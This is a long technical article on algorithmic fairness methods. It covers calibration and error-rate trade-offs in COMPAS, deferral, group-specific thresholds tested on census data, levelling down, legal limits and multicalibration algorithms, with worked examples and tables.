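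Suppose two groups have base rates of 0.50 and 0.30, and average scores of 0.25 and 0.15 among members without a new arrest. If everyone in the second group received its base rate, its average among those members would be 0.30. To match the first group's 0.25, the method needs α = (0.25 − 0.15)/(0.30 − 0.15), or two-thirds.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 before | Group 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
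| Average score without a new arrest (x) | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Average shortfall from 1 with a new arrest (1 − y) | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.58 |

Group 2's scores are still calibrated, because 30% of a random sample of the group will be arrested again. But the gap between the groups in the other error rate has grown from 0.10 to 0.33. Pleiss and colleagues prove that when base rates differ, calibrated scores can equalize at most one error rate across groups, unless prediction is perfect.

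Pleiss and colleagues raise two objections to their own method. It harms one group without helping the other, and it randomly selects who in that group is harmed. A defendant with a score of 0.05 could get 0.30 instead and stay in jail because of a random draw. *Algorithmic Fairness with Monotone Likelihood Ratios* calls this "an intuitively disturbing procedure". Another algorithm might spread the harm more evenly, but Pleiss and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve the same equality with fewer errors while preserving calibration.

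In experiments by Pleiss and colleagues, the method did little harm to predictions of heart disease in middle-aged and older adults, because the chosen measure of error was already almost equal between the two groups. On COMPAS, equalising the false positive measure was impossible because, even if every white defendant had received the white base rate as a score, their average score would have been too low to match black defendants' average. The researchers recommend collecting more data or better inputs for the group with more errors, which would reduce errors instead of redistributing them.

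### Equalising several rates by deferring cases

Canetti, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions*, equalise more measures by letting the system leave some decisions to someone else. They start with a score that is calibrated within each group and defer cases at random. They set the probability of deferral for each score and group so that the remaining cases have the same distribution of scores in both groups. Any shared cut-off then gives equal PPV, FPR, FNR and negative predictive value (the share of low-risk labels that are right) among the decided cases.

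In the example below, each group has 100 people, all scores are either 0.8 or 0.2, and the tool labels everyone with 0.8 high-risk.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People scoring 0.8 and 0.2 | 50 and 50 | 20 and 80 |
| FPR and FNR with no deferral | 20% and 20% | 6% and 50% |
| Deferred cases | 30 scoring 0.8 | 30 scoring 0.2 |
| Decided cases scoring 0.8 and 0.2 | 20 and 50 | 20 and 50 |
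| FPR and FNR among decided cases | 9% and 38% | 9% and 38% |
| New arrests among deferred cases | 24 of 30 | 6 of 30 |

Deferral moves the difference in base rates into the deferred cases, where 80% of one group and 20% of the other will have a new arrest. If a judge follows the scores in those cases, the original error rates return. The error rates are also equal only if deferred people are left out of the calculation. Among all people without a new arrest, including those deferred, the tool's own false positive rate is 8% for group 1 and 6% for group 2.

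On COMPAS, Canetti and colleagues found that equalising all four measures meant deferring mainly people with very high or very low scores, whereas ordinary abstention defers the least certain cases. They had to defer about 25% of all decisions if they deferred only white defendants or equal shares of both groups, and 36% if they deferred only black defendants. They also tried deferring the cases between two thresholds, set separately for each group. This deferred fewer than 20% of decisions and roughly equalised both predictive values, but it was much stricter towards black defendants.

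Deferral may also keep a defendant in jail until another hearing, and the judge who takes over can make mistakes too. As Canetti and colleagues acknowledge, the impossibility results still apply to the process as a whole.

### Which difference is unfair

ProPublica replied to Northpointe that a tool that serves judges well can look very different to the defendants it wrongly labels as future criminals. Chouldechova shows how such errors can lead to unequal punishment. If a high-risk label adds 12 months to a sentence, the 21-point gap in false positive rates widens the average sentence gap between black and white defendants with no new arrest by 2.6 months. Criminal history explains only part of the gap in false positive rates. After adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, Chouldechova found that black defendants with no new arrest still had 1.7 times the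 odds of a high-risk label that white defendants had.

Without calibration within each race, the same score could mean a 70% risk for one race and a 50% risk for another. Kleinberg and colleagues note that a judge would then have a clear incentive to treat people with that score differently by race.

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that fairness doesn't require equal error rates. In his thought experiment, people receive coins labelled with their true chance of landing heads and are randomly assigned to one of two rooms. An algorithm reads each label and predicts heads if the chance exceeds 0.5. Room A has 12 coins with a 0.75 chance and 8 with 0.125, while room B has 10 with 0.6 and 10 with 0.4. Half the coins in each room land heads, but the false positive rate is 30% in room A and 40% in room B, and the false negative rate is 10% in room A and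 40% in room B. Hedden argues that the algorithm is nevertheless fair to people in both rooms. Of the eleven statistical criteria he considers, the example leaves only calibration within groups as a possible requirement of fairness.

Hedden accepts that race, unlike a randomly assigned room, affects people's circumstances and behaviour. A reply published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute argues that the example therefore doesn't apply to most automated decision systems in use, and that some of the criteria he rejects may still be necessary for them. Hedden's claim is also limited to predictions. He allows that courts might respond to unjust outcomes by using different risk thresholds for different groups, so someone can defend calibrated scores without opposing group-specific thresholds.

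Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* that even calibration is unnecessary. He imagines 500 men and 500 women applying for a job. Because of past discrimination, 180 of the men are qualified but only 20 of the women. A hiring committee judges each applicant correctly 90% of the time, regardless of sex, so both error rates are 10% for men and women. But the committee is right about 162 of the 194 men it considers qualified (84%) and only 18 of the 66 women (27%). Few people would say that the committee is biased against men, or that it should correct the imbalance by favouring them.

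Lippert-Rasmussen argues that if unequal calibration isn't unfair in hiring, anyone who considers it unfair in sentencing has to explain the difference. He rejects several explanations, including the use of a computer, because replacing the hiring committee with a computer that reached identical verdicts wouldn't give any applicant a new complaint. The philosopher Robert Long argues that unequal false positive rates give a black defendant no reason to wish he were white, because he would have received the same COMPAS score if he had been white and otherwise identical. Lippert-Rasmussen applies the same reasoning to unequal calibration, since an unqualified man would have had the same 10% chance of passing as qualified if he had been a woman.

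Lippert-Rasmussen concludes that unequal calibration isn't unfair when it merely reflects different base rates. He doesn't recommend that judges adjust scores by race, because preventing crime and preserving the courts' legitimacy also matter. In a later version of the argument, *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), he adds that perhaps neither calibration nor equal error rates define fairness.

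The hiring example doesn't fully answer the worry about how people use scores. An employer who learned that the committee was right about only 27% of the women it approved would have a reason to doubt all of them, including the 18 who are qualified. Still, in both the coin and hiring examples, the procedure ignores group membership, and the unequal statistic comes entirely from the make-up of the groups. Unequal error rates or unequal calibration are therefore a reason to investigate a system, but they can't establish unfair treatment by themselves.

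Another approach is to choose the fairness measure based on how the score will be used. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) favours equal false positive rates for detention, where a false positive means locking up someone who would not have offended. It suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads only to a second look, and calibration for a clinical score that a doctor interprets. This doesn't settle the dispute over COMPAS, because judges read its scores as estimates of risk and also use them to decide whom to detain.

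## Group-specific thresholds tested on census data

Group-specific thresholds can equalise error rates after training. A large experiment on US census data found that, at least for tabular data, this simple method is no worse than building fairness into training, contrary to what many researchers had assumed for years.

### Equalised odds and equal opportunity

Hardt and colleagues proposed the method in 2016, with two possible targets:

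- *Equalised odds*, the stricter target, requires equal true and false positive rates across groups.
- *Equal opportunity* requires only the same true positive rate, where the positive class is the favourable outcome, such as repaying a loan. The lender accepts the same share of creditworthy applicants from each group, but possibly different shares of those who will default.

Both targets allow a perfect classifier even when base rates differ. *Demographic parity*, which requires the same acceptance rate in every group, doesn't.

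Equal opportunity requires a point at the same height on each group's ROC curve, and one fixed cut-off per group is normally enough to achieve this. Equalised odds requires the same point for every group, but the curves may meet only at the ends, where the classifier accepts everyone or no one. Hardt and colleagues solve this by choosing at random between two cut-offs. The average result lies on the straight line between the two corresponding points on the group's curve, so a group can reach any point between its curve and the diagonal that represents random guessing.

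Suppose a lender scores 200 applicants from each of two groups as high, middle or low, and half of each group would repay.

| Score | Group A: would repay | Group A: would default | Group B: would repay | Group B: would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50 | 0 | 60 | 20 |
| Middle | 30 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Low | 20 | 90 | 20 | 50 |

The score ranks applicants more accurately in group A than in group B. The next table shows whom the lender accepts under three rules. Each rule makes as few errors as its condition allows.

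| Rule | A: repayers accepted | A: defaulters accepted | B: repayers accepted | B: defaulters accepted | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness condition | 80 | 10 | 60 | 20 | 90 |
| Equal opportunity | 80 | 10 | 80 | 50 | 100 |
| Equalised odds | 60 | 20 | 60 | 20 | 120 |

Equal opportunity lowers the cut-off for group B. Under equalised odds, the lender can't bring B up to A's original results, because no cut-off on B's scores accepts 80 repayers and only 10 defaulters. The lender has to make A's results worse, by accepting all of A's high scorers and a random fifth of everyone else in A. Accuracy in A falls from 85% to 70%, while accuracy in B stays at 70%. In general, the best trade-off available under equalised odds is the lowest of the group curves at each false positive rate.

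Hardt and colleagues also applied these rules to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. They assumed a lender who profits from a group of borrowers only if at least 82% of them don't default on any account. The table shows profit as a share of what the lender could earn by using the most profitable cut-off for each of four racial groups.

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One cut-off for everyone | 99.3% |
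| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Among applicants who would not default, Black applicants were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian applicants when everyone faced the same cut-off. Equalised odds removed this difference but made loans slightly harder to get for creditworthy people in all groups. The scores were most accurate for white applicants, but under equalised odds the lender could no longer use that extra accuracy.

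Hardt and colleagues see the lost profit as a useful incentive, because the lender can recover some of it by collecting better information on groups whose outcomes it predicts badly. But some applicants lose out too. In the example above, 20 fewer creditworthy people in group A get a loan, and nobody in group B gains one.

The method also can't distinguish between reasons for a group difference. Hardt and colleagues construct two cases with identical statistics for scores, groups and outcomes. In one, the best score uses group membership or a stand-in for it, such as the languages spoken at home. In the other, the best score uses only wealth, which predicts repayment and differs between groups. Many people would see a moral difference between lenders using these two scores, but equalised odds requires the same correction from both.

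### When thresholds are close to the best possible

Hardt and colleagues prove that if the score is *Bayes-optimal*, a method with access to the whole application can't do better than a threshold rule that uses only the score and the group. A score is Bayes-optimal if it equals the true probability of a positive outcome given all the data the model has about the person, including the group.

The proof starts with any classifier that satisfies equalised odds. A new rule then gives each applicant the decision that the classifier makes for a random person with the same score and group. Both people have the same chance of repaying, so each group's error rates stay the same on average. The new rule needs only the score and the group, but it is as accurate and as fair as the original classifier.

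Real scores are only approximations. To measure how far a score is from the optimal one, choose a cut-off, a group and a true outcome, and compare the shares of people that the two scores place above the cut-off. Let d be the largest such difference over all choices. The best equalised-odds rule based on the real score then satisfies

expected loss ≤ lowest possible loss under equalised odds + 2√2 × d

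If every error has a loss of 1 and d is 0.01, using thresholds gives an error rate at most 2.8 percentage points above that of the best fair classifier. The best fair classifier may itself be inaccurate, so this bound doesn't guarantee a low error rate.

### A base model that discards the useful input

In *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) construct a case in which adjustment after training fails completely. Each person has a group, one other feature and an outcome, each either 0 or 1, and half of all outcomes are 1. The group matches the outcome with probability 1 − ε, and the feature does so with probability 1 − 2ε.

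With ε = 0.05, the group matches the outcome 95% of the time, and the feature matches it 90% of the time. A classifier trained only to minimize errors predicts from the group alone, because the group matches the outcome more often when the two disagree. It predicts "yes" for everyone in group 1 and "no" for everyone in group 0, with an error rate of 5%.

The answers now contain no information beyond the group. The operator can equalise error rates only by saying "yes" equally often in both groups, regardless of outcome, which gives an error rate of 50%. A classifier that used only the feature would have an error rate of 10% and equal error rates in both groups.

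The problem here is the yes-or-no output. If the base model had instead given accurate probabilities, the feature would still be visible in them:

| Group | Feature | Probability of a positive outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.68 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.32 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

With a shared cut-off of 0.5, the classifier's predictions match group membership. With cut-offs of 0.8 for group 1 and 0.2 for group 0, the predictions match the feature, which gives a 10% error rate and equal treatment of the groups.

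Probabilities don't help if the model is too restricted to use both inputs. Woodworth and colleagues give a second version in which a linear model may use only one input. Even when trained to give good probabilities, the model keeps the group and drops the feature. They conclude that fairness generally has to be built into training. They propose training under an approximate equal-error constraint, then correcting the remaining gap on fresh data.

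### Eleven thousand models

In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) studied how often real models lose information in this way. They used records from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey for five prediction tasks: income, commuting time, public health insurance, changes of address and employment. Each dataset had between 0.6 and 2.3 million rows, and the groups were the four largest racial categories in the data.

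The experiments used four learning methods: logistic regression, random forests, neural networks and *gradient boosting*, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. They also used five fairness methods, two that alter the data before training and three that change the training itself. Not every fairness method works with every learning method, so there were 16 pairings, plus the four learning methods on their own. Training each of these 20 combinations with 50 random settings produced 1,000 models per task. Repeating the five tasks with only the two largest racial groups, and adding a survey of medical spending, brought the total to 11,000 models.

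Cruz and Hardt argue that two mistakes had distorted earlier comparisons. Researchers typically used thresholds to enforce exactly equal error rates, while the competing methods left some gap and so kept more accuracy. The competing methods also often started from a different base model, so an apparent gain from fairness training could simply reflect better scores. *Unprocessing* addresses both problems:

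1. Train all 1,000 models.
2. For each model, find the group-specific cut-offs that give the highest accuracy on validation data, ignoring fairness. This is the unprocessing step. It removes the effect of the fairness method on the decisions and shows how accurate the underlying scores are.
3. Select the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing.
4. Using that model's scores, find the most accurate cut-offs for each permitted gap in error rates, starting at zero and rising in steps of 0.01.
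5. Compare the results on test data with all 1,000 models as originally trained.

Suppose a plain model has 82% accuracy and an error-rate gap of 0.30, while a fairness-trained model has 79% accuracy and a gap of 0.05, so neither is better on both measures. If unprocessing raises the fairness-trained model's accuracy only to 81%, the plain model probably has the better scores. New cut-offs should then be able to reduce the plain model's gap to 0.05 while keeping at least 79% accuracy.

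On all five tasks, the one selected model with group-specific thresholds matched or beat every other model at every gap size, within 95% confidence intervals. The same was true with two racial groups and in the medical survey, although the survey had only about 49,000 records and its intervals were wide.

The selected model always used gradient boosting, but on three of the five tasks it had also been trained with a fairness method. For commuting time and employment, the method removed correlations between race and the other inputs, and for changes of address, it trained models under a range of fairness penalties. Fairness methods can therefore improve the scores' accuracy before thresholds are applied. Cruz and Hardt suggest that extra computing time may explain some of this advantage. One of the two best-performing fairness methods took about ten times as long to train as plain gradient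 boosting, whereas finding the thresholds usually took a few seconds once the scores were available.

The experiment therefore supports training for the best possible scores, then using the thresholds to balance the groups. It doesn't show that plain training always gives the best scores.

Cruz and Hardt also prove that if a score is calibrated within every group, the cut-off with the lowest expected cost is the same for all groups:

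t = cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

If both kinds of error cost the same, the cut-off is 0.5. For the lender above, a loan to a defaulter costs 82/18 times as much as turning away someone who would repay, so the cut-off is a 0.82 probability of repayment. If the base model is calibrated within groups, separate cut-offs can therefore change who is misclassified but can't reduce the total cost of the errors. This also explains why unprocessing barely changed the models trained without a fairness method.

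The experiment is consistent with the counterexample, which depends on a base model that has discarded a useful input. With large tables and a few informative columns, gradient boosting may come close to the Bayes-optimal score, and thresholds work well under that condition. Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text, where models more often learn misleading cues, and group thresholds helped little with the toxicity scores described earlier.

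### Comparisons since 2024

Fairness-aware training did better than adjustments made after training in some later tests. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (Xian and Zhao, 2024) compared such adjustments with two methods that change training, using census data, COMPAS and 393,423 short biographies. For the biographies, a BERT model predicted which of 28 jobs each person had. None of the classifiers was given a person's group when making a decision.

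The fairness-trained models could reach higher accuracy, but in most cases they couldn't reduce the gap between groups as far as the adjusted models did, especially on tasks with many classes. Xian and Zhao attribute this to the difficulty of training. One of the methods trains two networks against each other, which is unstable, and the other has to train and combine many classifiers. Finding the best adjustment for a finished model is a much simpler problem, which a standard solver can solve exactly. An operator may therefore do better with fairness-aware training if a moderate gap is tolerable, and with an adjustment if the gap must be very small.

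Using both kinds of method doesn't reliably combine their advantages. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) reports experiments on two tabular datasets in which models were trained for fairness up to a set level and then adjusted for equalised odds. The results generally fell between those of the two methods used alone.

*Where to Intervene?* (2026) tested models trained on synthetic records, which an algorithm generates to protect the privacy of the people in the original data. Adjustments after training reduced group differences more reliably than changes to the data or the training process. *Reject option classification* was the most consistent adjustment. It favours the disadvantaged group in cases close to the decision boundary, which amounts to using a different cut-off for each group when there are two. A version of Pleiss and colleagues' method,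 which preserves calibration while equalising one error rate, gave the most variable results.

*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) found that many fairness methods didn't reliably beat carefully tuned ERM on seven image datasets. The choice of optimiser, learning rate and pretrained starting model clearly affected fairness. Combining several kinds of data augmentation, which trains the model on altered copies of the images, consistently reduced group differences without lowering accuracy. This suggests that better training can still improve an image classifier's scores, so an operator who can retrain should try that before settling for thresholds.

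### The cost of levelling down

Even the best available trade-off can be a bad one. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) applied equalised-odds thresholds to four census tasks, mostly with logistic regression. Accuracy fell by 13.3 percentage points both overall and in the worst-off combination of race and sex.

Plain accuracy exaggerates the damage, because the thresholds also change how often the model predicts a positive. *Balanced accuracy*, the average of the shares of positives and negatives that the model classifies correctly, fell by 5.7 points overall and by 3.2 points in the worst-off combination. Tomar calls this *levelling down*, making groups more equal by making results worse.

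This is consistent with Cruz and Hardt's result, because they compared thresholds with other ways of reaching the same gap, and those alternatives may lose just as much accuracy. Tomar also used a weaker type of base model for the main results and didn't trace the whole range of possible gaps. Allowing a small gap can preserve a lot of accuracy. In one example from Cruz and Hardt, permitting a difference of 0.05 kept each group on its own ROC curve without random decisions.

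Wilms and Heitz (2026) prove in *Fairness vs Performance* that, for a wide range of fairness measures, the best trade-offs between fairness and performance always consist of group-specific cut-offs on the true probability. The proof covers measures based on one average per group, so it excludes equalised odds, which involves two rates. Some of the best rules select people below a cut-off rather than above it, so equality can favour harmful decisions.

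In one example, a treatment helps sick people and harms healthy ones, and a decision rule aims to give two groups the same average benefit. To close the gap, the rule first extends treatment to everyone in the better-off group, including people the treatment will probably harm. It then withholds treatment from the members of that group who are most likely to be sick. Both steps reduce inequality without helping anyone in the worse-off group.

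*Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) reports that fairness methods for tabular data often help the disadvantaged group but significantly harm the advantaged one. It tests an alternative on 32 tasks, applying the fairness method only to the disadvantaged group and keeping the original predictions for everyone else. Compared with applying the method to both groups, this gave the advantaged group more favourable decisions and a higher true positive rate, with similar results for the disadvantaged group. This approach is harder to use when the number of loans, jobs or hospital beds is fixed, because a favourable decision for one person means an unfavourable one for someone else.

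### Group labels, small samples and the law

Many organisations don't collect the group labels that these thresholds require for each new case, and some people decline to give them. Xian and Zhao instead predict the probability of each group from the other inputs and use those probabilities to weight the cut-offs. Suppose that demographic parity requires cut-offs of 0.40 for one group and 0.60 for another. Someone with a 70% chance of belonging to the first group then gets a cut-off of 0.7 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.46. The gap between groups closes fully only if the predicted group probabilities are well calibrated. In most of their tests, using the true group reduced the gap more than using the predicted one.

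Small groups make the cut-offs themselves unreliable. If one group has two positive cases in the sample and another has three, the only true positive rates they can share are 0% and 100%. Equality on a sample also doesn't guarantee equality in the population. Woodworth and colleagues give a sample size that is enough to distinguish exact equality from a gap of at least α with probability 1 − δ:

n > 16 ln(32/δ) / (α² × P)

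Here P is the population share of the rarest combination of group and outcome. For a gap of 10 percentage points, 95% reliability and a combination that makes up 1% of the population, the formula gives a sample of about a million people. This bound is cautious, so a smaller sample may often be enough. But the required sample size is inversely proportional to P, and it quadruples when the gap to be detected is halved.

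The law may also forbid group-specific thresholds. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibited employers from adjusting scores or using different cut-offs on employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin (42 U.S.C. § 2000e-2(l)). For a hiring test, its wording appears to rule out both separate thresholds and separate temperatures for each race. Whether a classifier's score counts as an employment-related test may depend on how the employer uses it.

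Leaving group membership out of the model doesn't necessarily prevent group-specific thresholds. Wilms and Heitz examined a model trained on census records, without the protected attribute, to balance accuracy against equal acceptance rates. They sorted people into 25 bins by estimated probability and calculated the share of each group that the model accepted in each bin. At a setting that favoured equality, the model had in effect learned a lower cut-off for one group than for the other, though neither cut-off was sharp. It could do this because other inputs were correlated with the group.

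This was one model on one dataset, but Wilms and Heitz expect other methods that seek the best trade-off to behave similarly. They ask whether a law that treats explicit group thresholds as discrimination should treat such a model the same way. Discrimination cases can also depend on whether the decision-maker could have achieved its goal with less inequality. At a given level of performance, the least unequal rule may use separate thresholds for each group, which the decision-maker may not be allowed to do.

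## Recalibrating many groups at once

Group-specific thresholds and temperatures use only a case's score and its group. An adjustment that also uses the input features, such as the words of a comment, can distinguish cases with the same score. It can therefore change the ranking within a group and remove errors that would remain at any threshold. Unlike an ensemble, this kind of adjustment needs only one trained base model.

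### Recalibrating clusters of faces

The simplest step beyond a shared temperature is to fit a separate temperature for each group. *FairCal* (Salvador, Cairns and colleagues, 2021) tests a similar method, which fits a more flexible calibration map for each group, and another method that needs no group labels.

The task was face verification, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. A neural network converts each photograph into a list of numbers, its features, and the score is the similarity between the two lists. In one comparison, a shared cut-off that wrongly matched 5% of all pairs of different people produced false matches 15 times as often for Black people as for white people.

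FairCal works in three steps:

1. Sort the photographs in a calibration set into 100 clusters with similar features, ignoring ethnicity.
2. For each cluster, fit an increasing map from similarity to the probability of a match, using all pairs with at least one photograph in the cluster.
3. Convert the similarity of each new pair with its cluster's map. If the photographs belong to different clusters, average the two results, weighted by the number of calibration pairs behind each map.

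Suppose one cluster's map, based on 3,000 pairs, converts a similarity of 0.6 to a probability of 0.9, while another's, based on 1,000 pairs, converts it to 0.5. A pair with that similarity and one photograph in each cluster gets a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.80.

The table compares FairCal with two alternatives, a single calibration map for everyone and a separate map for each labelled group. RFW and BFW are datasets of face pairs. The calibration error is an average over the groups, calculated without bins.

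| Dataset and network | Calibration error: shared map | FairCal | One map per group | AUROC: shared map | FairCal | One map per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFW, FaceNet (VGGFace2) | 6.37 | 1.37 | 1.18 | 88.3 | 90.6 | 89.7 |
| RFW, FaceNet (Webface) | 5.55 | 1.75 | 1.35 | 84.0 | 86.7 | 85.2 |
| BFW, FaceNet (Webface) | 6.77 | 3.09 | 2.23 | 96.1 | 96.9 | 97.3 |
| BFW, ArcFace | 2.57 | 2.49 | 1.41 | 97.4 | 97.4 | 98.9 |

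Using group labels gave the best calibration in all four cases, but FairCal ranked pairs better on RFW because features can distinguish more kinds of face than four ethnic labels can. The label-based method's higher AUROC on BFW is partly an artefact, because BFW includes pairs from different groups and the method automatically rejects them, which is always correct.

FairCal also reduced the 15-fold difference in false matches to 1.2-fold. It helped least with ArcFace, the most accurate network. An operator would probably have to refit the maps for photographs that differ substantially from those in the calibration set.

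### Multicalibration

Clusters may still miss a badly served group, especially one that cuts across several of them. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) proposed a stricter standard, *multicalibration*, which requires calibration within every group in a specified collection, even when the groups overlap. The collection could contain every group defined by a combination of four attributes. With ten yes-or-no attributes to choose from, there are 3,360 such groups.

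The formal definition allows a tolerance α. A score is α-calibrated on a group if, for every value v, the members who receive v have an average true probability within α of v. This check may leave out up to a fraction α of the group. A score is α-multicalibrated if it is α-calibrated on every group in the collection.

Multicalibration rules out a weakness of ordinary calibration within groups. Suppose half of a community's members are certain to repay a loan and the other half certain to default. A lender who gives everyone a score of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated for the community, but treats both halves alike. If the lender can identify the reliable half from its data, multicalibration requires a score near 1 for them. The method of Pleiss and colleagues, which replaces some people's scores with their group's base rate, can fail multicalibration for the same reason.

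The algorithm repairs one error at a time:

1. Divide the scores into narrow ranges. Each combination of a group and a score range is a *cell*.
2. Find a sufficiently large cell whose average score differs from the observed rate by more than the tolerance.
3. Shift every score in that cell by the difference, keeping the results between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat until no such cell remains, then replace the scores in each range with their average.

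The 100 comments from group B in the first section, for which no threshold gave fewer than 40 errors, illustrate the procedure. Suppose that 20 of the 50 comments with a score of 0.80 quote someone else, and that only 4 of those 20 are toxic. The tolerance is 0.10.

| | Comments | Toxic | Original score | After shift 1 | After shift 2 | After shift 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations | 20 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
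| Others with high scores | 30 | 26 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Others with low scores | 50 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Errors at a threshold of 0.5 | | | 40 | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| Mean squared error | | | 0.280 | 0.208 | 0.194 | 0.190 |

The first shift lowers the quotations' scores from 0.80 to 0.20, their observed rate of toxicity. Group B then has 70 comments with a score of 0.20, but 24 of them (34%) are toxic, so the second shift raises all 70 scores to 0.34. This makes the quotations' scores too high again, so the third shift lowers them. All remaining differences are within the tolerance.

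The quotations originally scored above the 50 low-scoring comments and now score below them. Temperature scaling could not have changed their order. The AUROC within group B rises from 0.60 to 0.76, and the number of errors falls below the previous minimum of 40.

The same shifts have to work on new comments. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) describes saving the shifts in a list and applying them in order to each new case. A new quotation with an original score of 0.80 would go through all three shifts.

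### The cost of searching many groups

The repairs must eventually stop because each one lowers the mean squared error. Shifting a cell's scores by δ to match its observed rate lowers the error by δ² times the cell's share of the population. If every repaired cell contains at least 1% of the population and is off by at least 0.10, each repair lowers the error by at least 0.0001. The error starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below 0, so there can be at most 10,000 repairs.

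This also explains why multicalibration, unlike equalised odds, doesn't have to reduce accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that the repaired score's squared error is at most slightly higher than the base model's, and that any large change in the scores is an improvement. But error rates can still differ between groups. Their example is Tay-Sachs disease, which is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. A multicalibrated genetic test could have a higher false positive rate for Ashkenazi Jews, and they don't think the testing company should lower the group's predicted risk to prevent that.

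The algorithm can overfit because it uses the results of earlier repairs to choose which cells to examine next. If it keeps reusing the same data, it can start correcting chance variation. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit this with techniques from data privacy, which restrict how much each repair depends on individual cases. The sample size their proof requires grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it is also proportional to 1/α^5.5, so halving the tolerance α multiplies it by about 45.

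Computing time is another obstacle, because the basic algorithm checks every group and its running time grows in proportion to their number. Faster searches exist for some structured collections of groups, but Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that finding the miscalibrated groups is in general as hard as a learning problem with no known efficient solution.

### When ordinary calibration is enough

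The repair needs labelled cases that the base model has not trained on, so a developer may have to hold back some training data for it. *When is multicalibration post-processing necessary?* (Hansen, Devic and colleagues, 2024) examined whether this is worthwhile. According to *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (Globus-Harris and Livni Navon, 2026), the study found that ordinary calibration methods produced better multicalibration on some benchmark tasks than reserving data for an explicit repair. One such method is isotonic regression, which fits an increasing step function to the scores.

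Futami and Ishida (2026), in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, found something similar with a design based on Hansen's. They used four tabular datasets, on income, credit-card default, mortgages and medical visits, and six types of base model, from decision trees to neural networks. With fully labelled data, the repair didn't always reduce multicalibration error on test cases, partly because many of the models had little of it to begin with.

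A theorem in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) partly explains why a well-trained model may need no recalibration. The theorem concerns a neural network with n nodes and the cells that a smaller network, with k nodes, can identify. Let β be the miscalibration in such a cell multiplied by the cell's share of the population. Attaching the smaller network to the larger one, with two extra nodes, can correct the error and lower the mean squared loss by at least β².

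If the original network already has nearly the lowest loss possible for its size, a large β means that slightly bigger networks could do much better. Since the loss lies between 0 and 1, this can be true at only a limited number of sizes. For any chosen α, at most (k + 2)/α sizes are exceptions. At every other size, a network whose loss is within ε of the minimum satisfies

β ≤ √(α + ε)

The guarantee is weak for small groups. For a cell with 2% of the population, a miscalibration of 5 percentage points corresponds to a β of 0.001. Ruling out a miscalibration of that size requires α + ε to be at most one-millionth. With k = 100, there could then be as many as 102 million exceptional sizes. Adding a penalty for network size to the training loss avoids the exceptions, but the loss must still be extremely close to its minimum.

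The theorem also assumes unlimited training data and doesn't show that the usual training algorithms get close enough to the minimum. Błasiok and colleagues warn against concluding that fairness "comes for free". There is less reason to expect small models to be multicalibrated, since even the logistic regression with the lowest possible loss may be miscalibrated overall. A network can also have low average loss without being calibrated for every group, as the identity gaps in Surana's toxicity model suggest, although chance may explain much of those gaps.

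### Boosted trees at Meta

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm requires the operator to list the groups in advance. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) report in *MCGRAD* that engineers at Meta often struggled to do this. With the paper's method, MCGrad, the operator only has to specify which features to search.

MCGrad uses gradient-boosted decision trees that take the features and the base model's prediction as inputs. A branch might therefore select comments that contain a quotation and have a score above 0.7, which is the kind of cell that the original algorithm repairs. The trees add a correction to the model's logit for the cases in each branch.

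Each correction can create new errors elsewhere, as in the worked example. MCGrad therefore runs another round of boosting with the corrected prediction as the new input. It stops when log loss on held-out cases no longer improves. If the first round doesn't help, it leaves the base model's predictions unchanged.

The researchers tested MCGrad on 11 public datasets, with logistic regression as the base model. They measured multicalibration error by the group with the strongest statistical evidence of miscalibration. The table gives the average reduction in this error for a large, automatically generated collection of groups and for a short list of fewer than 15. "Single-round trees" is an earlier boosting method that, like the original algorithm, uses a list of groups supplied by the operator.

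| Method | Reduction, large collection | Reduction, short list |
|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 56.1% | 54% |
| Single-round trees | 11.9% | 51% |
| Original algorithm | 1.4% | 36% |
| Isotonic regression | 9.6% | 16% |

The original algorithm helped the groups on its list but did almost nothing for the larger collection of groups, and it made multicalibration worse on four of the datasets. When MCGrad was stopped after a single round, its multicalibration error more than doubled on six datasets, and some of the largest datasets needed 20 or more rounds.

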